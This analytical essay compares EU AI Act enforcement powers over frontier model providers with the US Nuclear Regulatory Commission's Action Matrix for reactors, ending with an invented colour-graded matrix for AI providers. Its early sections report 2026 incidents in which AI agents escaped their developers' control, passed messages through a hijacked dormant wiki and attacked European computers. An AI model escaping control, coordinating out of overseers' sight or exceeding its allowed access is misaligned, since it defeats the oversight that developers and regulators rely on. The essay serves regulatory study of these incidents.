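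The Commission would have a stronger case over conduct after that date. If a company still had an inadequate risk assessment for a released model in September, the infringement continued into the period when fines were possible. A case over an incomplete or misleading answer to the October requests would be simpler still, because it would not depend on whether the Act covers internal tests.

The Commission would also have to prove intent or negligence. According to Zhang, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication between agents during tests in May but let the training continue. If the Commission can confirm this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the later incidents were unforeseeable. This evidence would not overcome the research exemption, because negligence does not bring an exempt activity within the law's scope.

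### The pressure to go further

In July, before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups asked the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a more specific request in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

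The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with what they call the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026 because the latest models gained dangerous hacking abilities and some systems attacked European computers after escaping control.

There is at least some evidence of a European victim, since Cornelißen reports that the wiki OpenAI's agents used as a message board came from Graz in Austria. Taking over a dormant wiki falls far short of the significant impact on the EU market that the Act requires for a systemic risk. The takeover matters mainly as evidence that a company can lose control of its agents, and more capable agents might choose a more important target.

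The letter makes its strongest case for evaluations, because the Commission has had answers only from the companies and had already found their voluntary documents inadequate. Its case for using every enforcement step is weaker. The later steps depend on what an evaluation finds, and a withdrawal ordered without those findings would be vulnerable to legal challenge. The signatories seem to be asking the Commission to start with evaluations and then move through the later steps, which is easier to defend than demanding the models' immediate removal.

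They also ask EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The board would address a limit of the EU's powers, since the Commission has little control over a test that a company runs in the United States. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

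Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have answered the letter publicly, and neither immediately replied to Bloomberg's questions about possible proceedings. The signatories argue that enforcement would benefit European companies. That argument could appeal to the heads of government they are addressing, but the AI Office and the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model or open proceedings.

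## How the NRC's Action Matrix works

Under the AI Act, the European Commission decides case by case how to respond to a problem with a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American civilian reactors, decides most of its responses in advance. It uses a table called the Action Matrix to assign each reactor to one of five columns according to the reactor's safety results. Each column lists the inspections, meetings and possible orders for reactors assigned to it.

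The Action Matrix is a table in the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC launched in April 2000. King (2026) explains in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics had found the previous system inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. King is the NRC's most senior staff official and reports to the five commissioners who head the agency. The current rules are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual chapter issued on 14 May that changed which results put a reactor in each column.

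### Cornerstones, indicators and findings

The NRC divides reactor safety into seven areas, which it calls cornerstones:

- initiating events: preventing faults that could challenge the safety systems;
- mitigating systems: keeping pumps, generators and other safety equipment ready to work;
- barrier integrity: keeping the fuel casing, the cooling system and the containment building sound;
- emergency preparedness: being able to respond to an accident;
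- occupational radiation safety: protecting workers;
- public radiation safety: preventing harmful releases;
- physical protection: guarding against sabotage and intruders.

The Action Matrix uses two kinds of evidence. The first is the performance indicator, a number that the operator reports about three weeks after each quarter ends. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group that served on the panel evaluating the process's pilot programme, counted nearly 20 indicators (UCS 2011). The NRC's *Plant Summaries* page describes the reporting as voluntary.

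The second is the inspection finding, a deficiency that NRC inspectors document and grade. At least two inspectors work permanently at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices. Every site gets the same baseline inspection programme, which King put at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site.

Indicators and findings share four colours, and the NRC designed the thresholds so that crossing one has a similar meaning for both.

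| Colour | Safety significance | Finding: added risk of core damage per year | Indicator: unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 3 |
| White | Low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | More than 3, up to 6 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | More than 6, up to 25 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 25 |

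Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly enough to break down or melt. To grade a finding, analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate how much the deficiency raised the chance of core damage, and for how long. Suppose a faulty emergency generator raises the risk by 6 in 100,000 per year while the fault lasts. If the fault lasts 30 days, it adds 6 × 10^-5 × 30/365, or about 5 in a million, and the finding is White. If it goes unnoticed for 90 days, it adds about 15 in a million, and the finding is Yellow.

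The shutdown indicator is based on how many times a running reactor shut down unexpectedly in the past four quarters. The operator multiplies that number by 7,000 and divides the result by the hours the reactor ran. Four shutdowns in 8,000 hours give 3.5, which is White. The 7,000 hours are about 80% of a year, so the indicator is roughly the number of unexpected shutdowns per year of normal operation.

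The risk calculation suits only the first three cornerstones. A badly run evacuation drill does not make core damage more likely, so the NRC grades findings on emergency preparedness, radiation safety and security mainly by fixed criteria. It has been revising the criteria for emergency preparedness and security.

The descriptions of the colours have become milder. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, June 2025), by the NRC's top staff official at the time, described White as "low to moderate" and Yellow as "substantial". The May 2026 manual describes White as "low" and Yellow as "moderate".

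A finding takes months to become final, because the NRC has to calculate the risk and the operator can contest the result. Once final, the finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors formally presented it to the operator. An appeal does not suspend it.

### The five columns

| Column | Results that put a reactor there | Extra inspection | Who meets the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
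| 1. Licensee response | All Green, or White findings that the operator identified itself | None | Nobody |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any number of other White results | Procedure 95001 | A branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Procedure 95002 | The head of the NRC region |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | The NRC's top staff official, and the commissioners |
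| 5. Unacceptable performance | A judgement by the NRC | Depends on the plan for restarting | The same as in column 4 |

In column 1, the operator fixes its own problems and the NRC carries out only the baseline programme. Since May 2026, a White finding that the operator identified itself no longer moves a reactor out of this column. Inspectors still check the repair, but in less depth than they would in column 2.

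The extra inspections in columns 2 to 4 are called supplemental inspections. In column 2, the operator must work out why the problem occurred, and inspectors check its analysis and remedy. If several White results fall in one cornerstone, the operator must also look for a common cause. The meeting that follows can be as simple as a conference call.

In Column 3, the operator must look beyond the equipment and examine whether weaknesses in its safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine how seriously staff treat safety, contributed to the problem. Inspectors assess for themselves how far the problem extends. If they find a cultural cause that the operator missed, the NRC can request an independent assessment. The closing meeting is normally public. The commissioners may summon an operator whose reactor stays in this column for three years.

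In column 4, the NRC examines the whole plant. The operator must have people outside the company assess its safety culture, and is expected to meet the commissioners within six months. The inspectors must also ask whether the NRC's own oversight responded properly to the decline before the reactor reached column 4.

After that inspection, the NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which lists what the operator has committed to do. It should also consider stronger steps, such as demanding information or ordering a shutdown, but it doesn't have to take any of them. Every quarter that the reactor stays in column 4, officials must consider whether to declare its performance unacceptable, and must record their decision.

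A reactor belongs in column 5 when the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect public health and safety. No set combination of colour ratings determines this. The manual's examples are multiple serious violations, lost confidence that the plant still matches its approved design, and managers who repeatedly fail to stop old problems from recurring. The NRC then issues a shutdown order and can also modify, suspend or revoke the licence. A reactor would normally pass through column 4 first but does not have to.

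To move back from column 2 or 3, an operator has to pass the supplemental inspection. If a White indicator returns to Green before the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute White finding, which keeps the reactor in its column. An operator that fails the inspection stays in the column and has to undergo another. Until 2023, a finding also counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the operator fixed the problem.

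Leaving column 4 is harder because the reactor stays there until inspectors confirm that the operator has met the conditions in the confirmatory action letter, even if no Yellow or Red result is still open. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC can keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

After the 2026 revision, it is unclear whether a single Yellow result that stays open for two years would eventually move a reactor to column 4. The column still has "repetitive" in its name, and another part of the manual has instructions for regional offices on cornerstones that stay degraded for more than five quarters, but the new entry criteria do not mention repetition.

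### One reactor through seven quarters

An invented reactor shows how the rules interact.

| Quarter | What happens | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first | All results are Green | 1 |
| Year 1, second | In May, inspectors present a fault in an emergency generator, which the NRC grades White in August | 2, counted from 1 April |
| Year 1, third | The operator reports four unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 hours, a White result | 2 |
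| Year 1, fourth | In October, inspectors present a failed safety pump, which the NRC grades Yellow in January | 3, counted from 1 October |
| Year 2, first | The operator investigates the causes | 3 |
| Year 2, second | In May, the reactor passes procedure 95002, which closes all open results. In June, inspectors present a fault in a second safety system | 1, for now |
| Year 2, third | In September, the NRC grades the second fault Yellow | 4, counted from 1 April |

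If the pump failure had been rated White, the reactor would have had three White results in the same broad area, reactor safety. Before 2026, that would have put it in column 3. Now it would stay in column 2, however many White results it had.

The last two rows follow an example in the manual. By September, the operator had fixed the pump and returned to column 1. But the second Yellow finding counts from 1 April, when the first was still open. Because the two findings overlap, the operator moves to column 4 and faces the most demanding inspection. Backdating prevents an operator from escaping a column only because the NRC took a few months to finish its calculation, though it seems harsh.

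### When the NRC departs from the table

The NRC allows exceptions, called deviations, for the rare cases in which the table would produce the wrong response. A regional office requests a deviation in writing, the head of the NRC's reactor office must agree, and the top staff official decides. That official informs the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the reasons. A deviation can increase or reduce the NRC's response, but it cannot change the reactor's column. The NRC must also examine whether the case shows that the rules need changing.

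Reactors that are shut down because of serious problems come under a separate process, set out in Inspection Manual Chapter 0350. Four conditions apply:

- the reactor is in column 4 or 5, or has had a significant event;
- it is shut down, or the operator has committed to shut it down;
- a regulatory hold, such as an NRC order, is in effect;
- NRC managers decide to use the process.

The normal quarterly assessments stop because many of the indicators mean little for a reactor that isn't running. A special panel oversees the plant, inspectors work through a restart checklist, and the reactor can restart only after the NRC authorises it in writing. An operator that shuts down voluntarily does not automatically enter this process and can stay in column 4 while it makes repairs.

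The NRC also handles deliberate violations, obstruction of the regulator and violations with actual safety consequences separately, under its general enforcement policy, which includes fines. It does so because a risk estimate does not capture what is wrong with them. A falsified record, for example, may add nothing to the risk of core damage. Any equipment or management problem behind the violation still gets a colour and counts in the Action Matrix.

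### Davis-Besse: green indicators and a hole in the reactor

The performance indicators for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been green when workers found, in March 2002, that leaking boric acid had corroded through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water.

None of the indicators measured corrosion of the lid, so they could stay green while it wore away. Inspections had not caught the damage either. The NRC knew that reactors of this type could develop cracks in the same area. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year. The staff then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February.

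The NRC put Davis-Besse under the Chapter 0350 process in April 2002, graded the failure Red in 2003 and allowed a restart in March 2004. That year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC's process was inadequate for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety. Safety groups have long cited the plant as proof that a reactor can receive green results while in serious danger.

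The NRC changed the process in response. Since December 2004, its annual reviews have had to consider outside bodies' conclusions about a plant, a rule that came from its Davis-Besse task force. In 2006, it added the safety-culture assessments now required for plants in columns 3 and 4.

The NRC also looks for patterns among minor findings. If at least 20 findings at a site in a year involve human performance, or at least 12 involve failure to identify and fix problems, it records a "cross-cutting theme". A theme does not change the reactor's column, but it seems to be a useful warning. According to Gavrilas, an NRC review found that plants with such themes were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of column 1. That review covered earlier thresholds. In January 2026, the commissioners told staff to re-evaluate the current ones or propose another objective method (Safford, 2026,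 in *Staff Requirements*).

### Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim

In 2010, the NRC issued a Yellow finding at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska because its flood defences, which relied partly on sandbags, would not have held against the flood the plant was supposed to withstand. The operator improved them before the Missouri River surrounded the site in June 2011. That month, a fire that the NRC later graded Red broke out in the plant's electrical equipment. The reactor had already been shut down for refuelling in April. The NRC moved it to the Chapter 0350 process in December 2011, and it did not run again until December 2013. Its owner closed it permanently in 2016 for economic reasons.

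In March 2013, a temporary crane at Arkansas Nuclear One collapsed while lifting a generator part of about 500 tonnes, killing one worker and injuring eight. The NRC issued a Yellow finding for each of the plant's two reactors in 2014, and another for each in January 2015 over flood protection. As the matrix prescribed, it moved both reactors to column 4 in March 2015, nearly two years after the accident. They stayed there until June 2018.

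Pilgrim in Massachusetts entered column 4 in September 2015 without any Yellow or Red results. The plant had too many unplanned shutdowns, and an NRC inspection found that it had not fixed the problems adequately. It then received another White finding about safety valves that had failed during a winter storm. Six weeks later, its owner announced that it would close the plant, mainly for financial reasons. The NRC returned Pilgrim to column 1 in March 2019, and the plant closed at the end of May.

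Under the May 2026 criteria, Pilgrim's White results would have left it in column 2. The NRC would have needed a deviation to carry out the broad inspection that column 4 triggered automatically.

No reactor appears to have been placed in column 5 since the process began. Each time a plant's problems were bad enough to keep it shut, the NRC instead relied on the operator's own shutdown and the Chapter 0350 process.

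### Where the reactors stand

For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the process were in column 1 and five were in column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Columns 3, 4 and 5 were therefore empty. Davies (2026) reported in March, in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, that the five reactors in column 2 were Hope Creek, Summer, the second South Texas reactor and both reactors at Watts Bar.

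At Hope Creek, for example, the NRC made a White finding because the operator failed to promptly identify and correct a water leak into an emergency diesel generator's oil system. The NRC issued a notice of violation for the failure in September 2025.

The NRC publishes each reactor's column and the reasons for it, but withholds details of security problems because they could help an attacker (NRC's *Action Matrix* page). The record is complete enough that Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, could use it to track the columns quarter by quarter from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023 (*Reactor Performance*, 2024).

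### The dispute over the thresholds

Operators think the process demands too much for the risk that remains. Their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked for greater consistency between inspectors, and its *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) recommended abolishing the NRC's regional offices to achieve it. The complaint about consistency has some basis, since King acknowledges that the regions once differed widely in how many Green findings they issued, and that the gap peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but inspectors still had to judge which deficiencies were more than minor.

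At an April 2026 meeting with industry, NRC managers stressed that any change had to focus on reasonable assurance of public health and safety (NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026)). By then, the agency had granted much of what operators wanted, under pressure from a 2024 nuclear energy law and a 2025 order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens.

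The most contested change was to stop adding up White results. Gavrilas argued that each White finding should get a response that fits its risk, and that since 2015 no plant had moved to column 3 because of accumulated White results. Ending the practice would free inspectors for other work. But she conceded that a plant with persistent problems might stay in column 2 longer than it should.

Two of the five commissioners objected. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* replied that the lack of such cases could mean the rule was working. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called the change premature because the NRC was about to stop counting White findings that operators identified themselves, and three of the remaining findings might be a reliable sign of decline. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) considered the staff's proposals sound. The change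 passed in January 2026, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) lists Nieh, by then chairman, and Weaver as the only two who approved the whole package.

The objectors seem to have the better case. The record since 2015 is weaker evidence than it looks, because in December 2015 the NRC had already raised the threshold for putting a reactor in column 3 from two White results in one cornerstone to three. There is also a numerical reason to add White findings together. Three that each raise the yearly risk of core damage by 5 in a million raise it by 15 in a million in total, and a single finding of that size would be Yellow.

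The case for not counting White findings that operators identify themselves is stronger. An operator that expects a penalty for every problem it reports has a reason not to look hard for problems. Gavrilas estimated that operators had identified about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024, so the change could remove a fair number of results from the table. Much depends on how strictly the NRC defines "identified". An operator should not get credit when equipment fails in front of its staff.

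The NRC is also cutting the inspections that produce findings. King estimated that the staff's proposals and those already approved would together reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. He pointed to better results across the industry, with about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the first five years, and about 70% fewer White, Yellow and Red findings a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

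The shutdown figures are good evidence of improvement, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is watching. The number of findings is weaker evidence, since it depends partly on how much inspectors look. King attributes the low number of Green findings in 2020 to the pandemic's effect on inspections. If fewer inspection hours lead to fewer findings, reactors will look better in the table even if their condition hasn't changed.

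As part of the cuts, the NRC staff also proposed dropping the separate procedure for verifying operators' performance indicators and moving its important parts into other inspections, because it had rarely uncovered an error that changed a reactor's column. This suggests that such errors were rare, though operators may have reported carefully because they expected the check.

Crowell had warned that the review "cannot be solely cutting inspections". In March 2026, the commissioners approved the cuts with some changes but ordered a broad assessment of their combined effects, which the NRC aims to finish in December 2028 (Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*). They also allowed staff to adjust the inspection programme again if safety declines significantly.

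The NRC also grades its own performance by colour. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that three of 17 measures for 2025 were red, including the completion of baseline inspections. Aird attributes the red rating for inspections to the government shutdown in the last quarter of the year and expects it to return to green in 2026.

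## The two systems compared step by step

The Commission's steps and the NRC's columns both run from routine contact to a forced stop, but they match only partly. The Commission uses most of its steps to gather evidence about a model, whereas the NRC uses its columns to rank performance it has already measured. The table puts each EU step above the nearest NRC column.

| | Trigger | Who decides | What the regulator does | How public | How it ends |
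|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: monitoring and informal talks | None needed | AI Office | Reads reports, talks to the provider | Usually private | No formal end |
| NRC: column 1 | All Green, or White findings the operator identified | The table | Carries out baseline inspections | Public letter and yearly public event | A worse result |
| EU: information request | A need to assess compliance | Commission | Demands documents and answers | No duty to publish | The provider answers |
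| NRC: no column, only quarterly reporting | The end of a quarter | Fixed schedule | Collects the same figures from every operator | Public, except for some security data | It repeats every quarter |
| EU: evaluation | Insufficient information, or an inquiry into systemic risk | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Tests the model | No duty to publish | No set end |
| NRC: columns 2 and 3 | A White result, or one Yellow | The table | Checks the operator's analysis and repair | Public letters; column 3 meeting normally public | The reactor passes the inspection |
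| EU: compliance measure, mitigation or commitment | A need for compliance, serious concern after an evaluation, or an offer | Commission | Sets or accepts the remedy | No duty to publish | No rule, except for commitments |
| NRC: column 4 | Two or more Yellow, or one Red | The table, then senior officials | Inspects the whole plant and lists the operator's promises in a letter | Public letters and meeting | Inspectors confirm that the operator kept its promises |
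| EU: restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission | Requests that the provider limit or stop supply | No duty to publish | No rule |
| NRC: column 5 | No reasonable assurance of safety | NRC, as a judgement | Orders a shutdown | Public column and meeting | NRC authorises a restart |
| EU: fine | Intentional or negligent breach | Commission | Hears the provider, then fines it | No duty to announce the case | Payment, or a decision closing the case |
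| NRC: outside the matrix | Deliberate violations and some others | NRC, under its enforcement policy | Cites the violation and can fine | Notices normally public | The operator corrects the violation |

### Steps that have no match

The information request has no corresponding NRC column because the NRC already receives much of what it needs. Every operator reports its performance indicators each quarter, and resident inspectors observe the plant directly. By the time a reactor reaches column 2, the NRC knows what went wrong and roughly how much it mattered, whereas the AI Office can begin an evaluation without knowing whether anything is wrong.

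An EU evaluation therefore has to both discover problems, as the NRC's baseline inspections do, and check whether remedies work, as its supplemental inspections do. Between those two inspections, the NRC expects the operator to work out the cause of the problem. The Commission came close to asking for this in October 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed after their models escaped. But Article 91 only lets the Commission request information, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could use it to make a company investigate something it had chosen not to.

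The two systems differ most at the bottom of the scale, where a reactor with a perfect record still gets the complete baseline programme, while the Act sets no minimum amount of checking for any model. King's figure of 2,012 hours a year for a two-reactor site comes to about 1,000 hours per reactor. If the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit each spent 1,600 hours a year only on checks, they could give 57 models the same number of hours. In practice they could cover far fewer, since they also have to prepare tests, write reports and handle urgent cases.

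The AI Office could start a small baseline programme under existing law. It can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, even if it doesn't suspect a breach, so it could test each leading provider's most capable model once a year after consulting the AI Board.

### Fixed triggers and discretion

Once the NRC has graded a finding Yellow, extra inspection follows whether or not an official thinks the plant deserves it. One aim of the process, according to the NRC's manual, is to help managers make "timely and predictable decisions". The AI Act uses the word "may" for nearly every power, so the Commission can usually choose whether to act. Its fixed duties are mostly procedural, such as consulting the AI Board before an evaluation or answering a qualified alert within two weeks.

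The NRC keeps more discretion than its matrix suggests. Its analysts choose the assumptions behind a risk estimate. Its senior officials choose among the stronger actions in column 4, and column 5 is entirely a matter of judgement. Managers can also leave an old design fault out of the matrix if the operator found it through a voluntary review, fixes it within a reasonable time and could not easily have found it through routine checks. The NRC's explanation of the process says only that crossing a threshold leads the agency to consider "a similar range of actions". The manual does not limit the agency's powers under the underlying law, the Atomic Energy Act.

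The matrix is a default, and the NRC can depart from it if it publishes its reasons. The Commission can decline to evaluate a model or to request a measure without giving reasons to anyone outside the Commission.

The events of 2026 give some support to the EU's approach. Nobody had an indicator for AI agents leaving each other messages on an abandoned wiki, and a fixed table would probably not have covered it, but the Commission could still ask about it. The NRC's indicators also missed a problem at Davis-Besse, where they stayed green while the reactor lid corroded.

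Fixed triggers are not necessarily faster, either. The NRC moved Arkansas Nuclear One to column 4 nearly two years after the crane accident, because it first had to grade the findings. The Commission took a few months to send its formal questions about the summer's incidents. The fixed trigger did guarantee that the NRC's inspection would happen, however busy the agency was and however much the operator objected.

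The matrix is also easier to copy than it looks, because it is a chapter in a staff manual, not part of a statute. The Commission could publish something similar as guidelines, which would have some legal force. In a 2005 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The NRC's rule on deviations is similar.

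### A licence to run and a right to sell

Running a commercial reactor in the United States requires an NRC licence, but a provider can sell a model in the EU without prior approval, whether or not it has signed the Code.

The two systems differ when the evidence is unclear. The NRC can order a shutdown when it "lacks reasonable assurance" that the operator will protect the public, so serious doubt counts against the operator. In the EU, a model stays on sale until the Commission has enough evidence to show that a measure is necessary and proportionate. A nuclear operator that withheld evidence would give the NRC a reason to doubt it, whereas an AI provider that did so might keep its model on the market for longer, although it would risk a fine.

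A licence also gives inspectors a design to check the plant against. The NRC has approved that design, including its pumps and flood defences, and an inspector can write a finding when the plant no longer matches it. AI evaluators have no approved design, and the nearest substitute is the Framework and Model Report, which the provider wrote and can revise.

The two regulators also differ in reach. An American reactor stays in one place for decades, and the NRC can send someone to inspect it. The Commission's authority comes from the EU market, so it covers American and Chinese companies that sell there but gives the Commission little control over a computer in California or a model file that someone has already downloaded.

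None of this shows that the EU should license AI models. The NRC licenses a slowly changing technology, and its officials have years to study each design. Requiring a European licence for every new model could delay useful releases by months, and the AI Office would need many more staff to review the applications properly. Requiring licences only for the few most capable models would be more practical, but it would need new legislation. Copying the Action Matrix would not create such a requirement, because the matrix applies only to plants that the NRC has already allowed to run.

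### Getting back to normal

An operator in column 2 or 3 knows it must pass the inspection to leave. For column 4, officials should write conditions that are as "clear and objective as possible", according to the manual. The manual also lists signs of real improvement, including new inspections that find no similar weaknesses and an improvement programme that has worked for some time. Under its guidance, such changes are expected to take longer than several quarters in most cases.

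The AI Act has no equivalent path to a lower level of supervision, because it has no levels of supervision. It does let the Commission close a case when the Commission accepts a binding commitment or finds no grounds for a fine.

The difference matters most to a provider after a restriction. Unless the Commission's request had provided for a retest, a provider that had fixed its model would have to ask the Commission to reconsider, and might have to go to court if the Commission did nothing.

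The NRC also reviews its own oversight when a reactor reaches column 4, but Articles 91 to 93 require no such review of the AI Office after a case. Such a review would be useful, especially when outsiders discover an incident before the office does.

### The enforcement pyramid

The Commission's plan to start with talks and keep its strongest powers in reserve resembles a well-known theory of regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, drew enforcement as a pyramid. Their example has six layers:

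- persuasion;
- a warning letter;
- a civil fine;
- criminal prosecution;
- suspension of a licence;
- permanent loss of the licence.

The layers get narrower towards the top because the regulator should use the severe ones less often. The regulator begins with persuasion, punishes a company that takes advantage of this, and cooperates again once the company reforms. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat.

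Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion because it is cheap, it preserves the goodwill of companies that want to comply, and companies tell a friendly inspector more than a hostile one. They also thought it suited industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI. But they argued that persuasion needs the threat of heavy penalties behind it, because regulators can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks".

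They cite an estimate from an official who ran American price controls in the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. This was one man's impression, but it explains why a few enforcement cases could affect a whole industry.

A very severe sanction may not be credible if it is the only one available. A company that cares only about money will comply when the expected cost of a sanction, meaning its probability multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of complying. Suppose compliance would cost €20 million and withdrawal of the company's model would cost it €1 billion, but the company sees only a 1% chance that the Commission would order withdrawal. The expected cost of refusing is €10 million, so the company refuses. If it instead faced a 30% chance of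 a €100 million fine, the expected cost would be €30 million and it would comply.

On this reasoning, the AI Act's strongest sanction is powerful, but its intermediate ones are weak. The Commission can talk to a provider or remove its model from the market. Between those steps it can impose fines, but these may take years, and it has no daily penalty to make delay expensive. The NRC's intermediate measures are milder, but operators can be almost certain that the NRC will apply them. A Yellow finding brings an inspection, a meeting with the head of the region and a lot of work for the plant's managers.

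#### Does escalation work?

Some of the best quantitative evidence for escalating enforcement comes from American air-pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat offenders more heavily and puts the worst on a list of high-priority violators. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. They calculated that without escalation, damage from pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Fines would have to rise by 519% to hold the damage constant.

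These results come from an economic model rather than an experiment, but the effects are large. The main question is how well they carry over to the AI Office. An environmental regulator can measure a plant's emissions, and it deals with the same plants for years. The AI Office also deals repeatedly with the same few companies, which should help, but it has no agreed measure of the harm it is trying to prevent.

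In *Responsive regulation*, a later statement of the theory on his website, Braithwaite lists several studies as evidence that it works. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a systematic review, found more mixed results. It identified 30 articles that directly assessed the approach, covering 24 separate examples. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight examples, did worse in six, and had results that were mixed, neutral or dependent on circumstances in ten. The review fairly summarises this as "it depends". Half of the favourable results included no numbers, and many of the studies looked at only the first few years.

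The review is more helpful on when escalation works. In its summary, Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reports that escalation should work better when companies know the regulator will follow through, and that a reputation for softness will probably weaken compliance across the industry. If the Commission collects answers from OpenAI and Anthropic and then does nothing visible for a year, other providers will conclude that it is unlikely to escalate.

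Escalation can also backfire, because a company that already distrusts the regulator may become more hostile after a harsh step. Local officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reversed the usual order by enforcing new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first, so that firms knew the rules were real, and becoming more flexible once they understood each firm. The Commission could do something similar with a quick, modest fine for an obvious breach, such as a training summary still missing after several reminders.

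But Regulatory Frontlines warns that a regulator focused on escalation may choose easy cases, because they take less effort and carry less risk of embarrassment. A missing training summary is much easier to prove than inadequate containment of an AI agent, so the AI Office could bring several successful cases about documents and still know little about the risks that worry it most.

Some companies also have good procedures on paper but do not apply them. The review concludes that monitoring works better for these companies than the threat of a large sanction. This supports something like the NRC's baseline inspections, which are probably more important for AI than any change to the size of fines.

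#### The part outsiders play

Ayres and Braithwaite worried that a regulator and a company that cooperate closely will become too comfortable with each other, so they proposed giving outside groups a formal part in regulation. Braithwaite still says that without third parties, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

The NRC gives outsiders much more information than the Commission does. If a reactor has been in column 3 or higher, the NRC schedules a public meeting, normally within 16 weeks of the end of the year, where people can ask officials questions. It withholds the details of security problems, but when one moves a reactor to column 3 or higher, it notifies the state governor, the Department of Homeland Security and Congress.

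That arrangement would suit AI quite well, since many details of an evaluation are too dangerous to publish. The Commission could announce that it had evaluated a model and say how seriously it took the results. It could give the details in confidence to the AI Board and a few members of the European Parliament. Outsiders now learn about most steps only if an official or a journalist chooses to tell them.

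### Published proposals

Researchers have often looked to nuclear regulation for ideas about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this work and calls the part on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. Some researchers treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel, as possible blueprints for an AI regulator. Wasil, for example, recommends "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds.

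Affirmative safety is closer to the NRC's licence than to its Action Matrix. Under affirmative safety, the developer has to make the case that its activity is safe enough, whereas the matrix sorts plants that already have permission to run. Both depend on someone being able to estimate how large a risk is.

Companies' own safety policies contain something closer to the matrix. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these policies partly on their key risk indicators, which are measurements that should trigger safeguards when they cross a threshold. An NRC performance indicator works in much the same way, except that the NRC sets the threshold and responds when the indicator crosses it.

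The scores show that the companies still fell well short in December 2025. One company got 22% for its indicators. For biological risks, it named two public tests of a model's knowledge but did not say what level of accuracy would be worrying. It also gave only one indicator for each type of risk. It scored zero on whether it had justified accepting levels of risk different from those accepted in other industries.

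Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation" would fit these policies. Under this scheme, a company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. The Code of Practice follows the scheme only in part, because signatories write their own Frameworks but no public body approves the thresholds in them.

### An invented matrix for AI providers

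A concrete case shows what fixed rules would add. The thresholds below are invented for illustration. They come from no law or published proposal.

| Colour | Late incident reports in the past four quarters | Attacks that get past the safeguards in an AI Office evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | Under 1% |
| White | 1 to 3 | 1% to under 10% |
| Yellow | 4 to 6 | 10% to under 40% |
| Red | 7 or more | 40% or more |

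The invented rule uses the NRC's conditions for each column. A White result puts a provider in column 2, where it must explain the cause within 30 days. One Yellow puts it in column 3, where it must also agree on a remedy and take a new test within three months. Two Yellows or one Red puts it in column 4, where it must limit the dangerous function to vetted customers until it passes.

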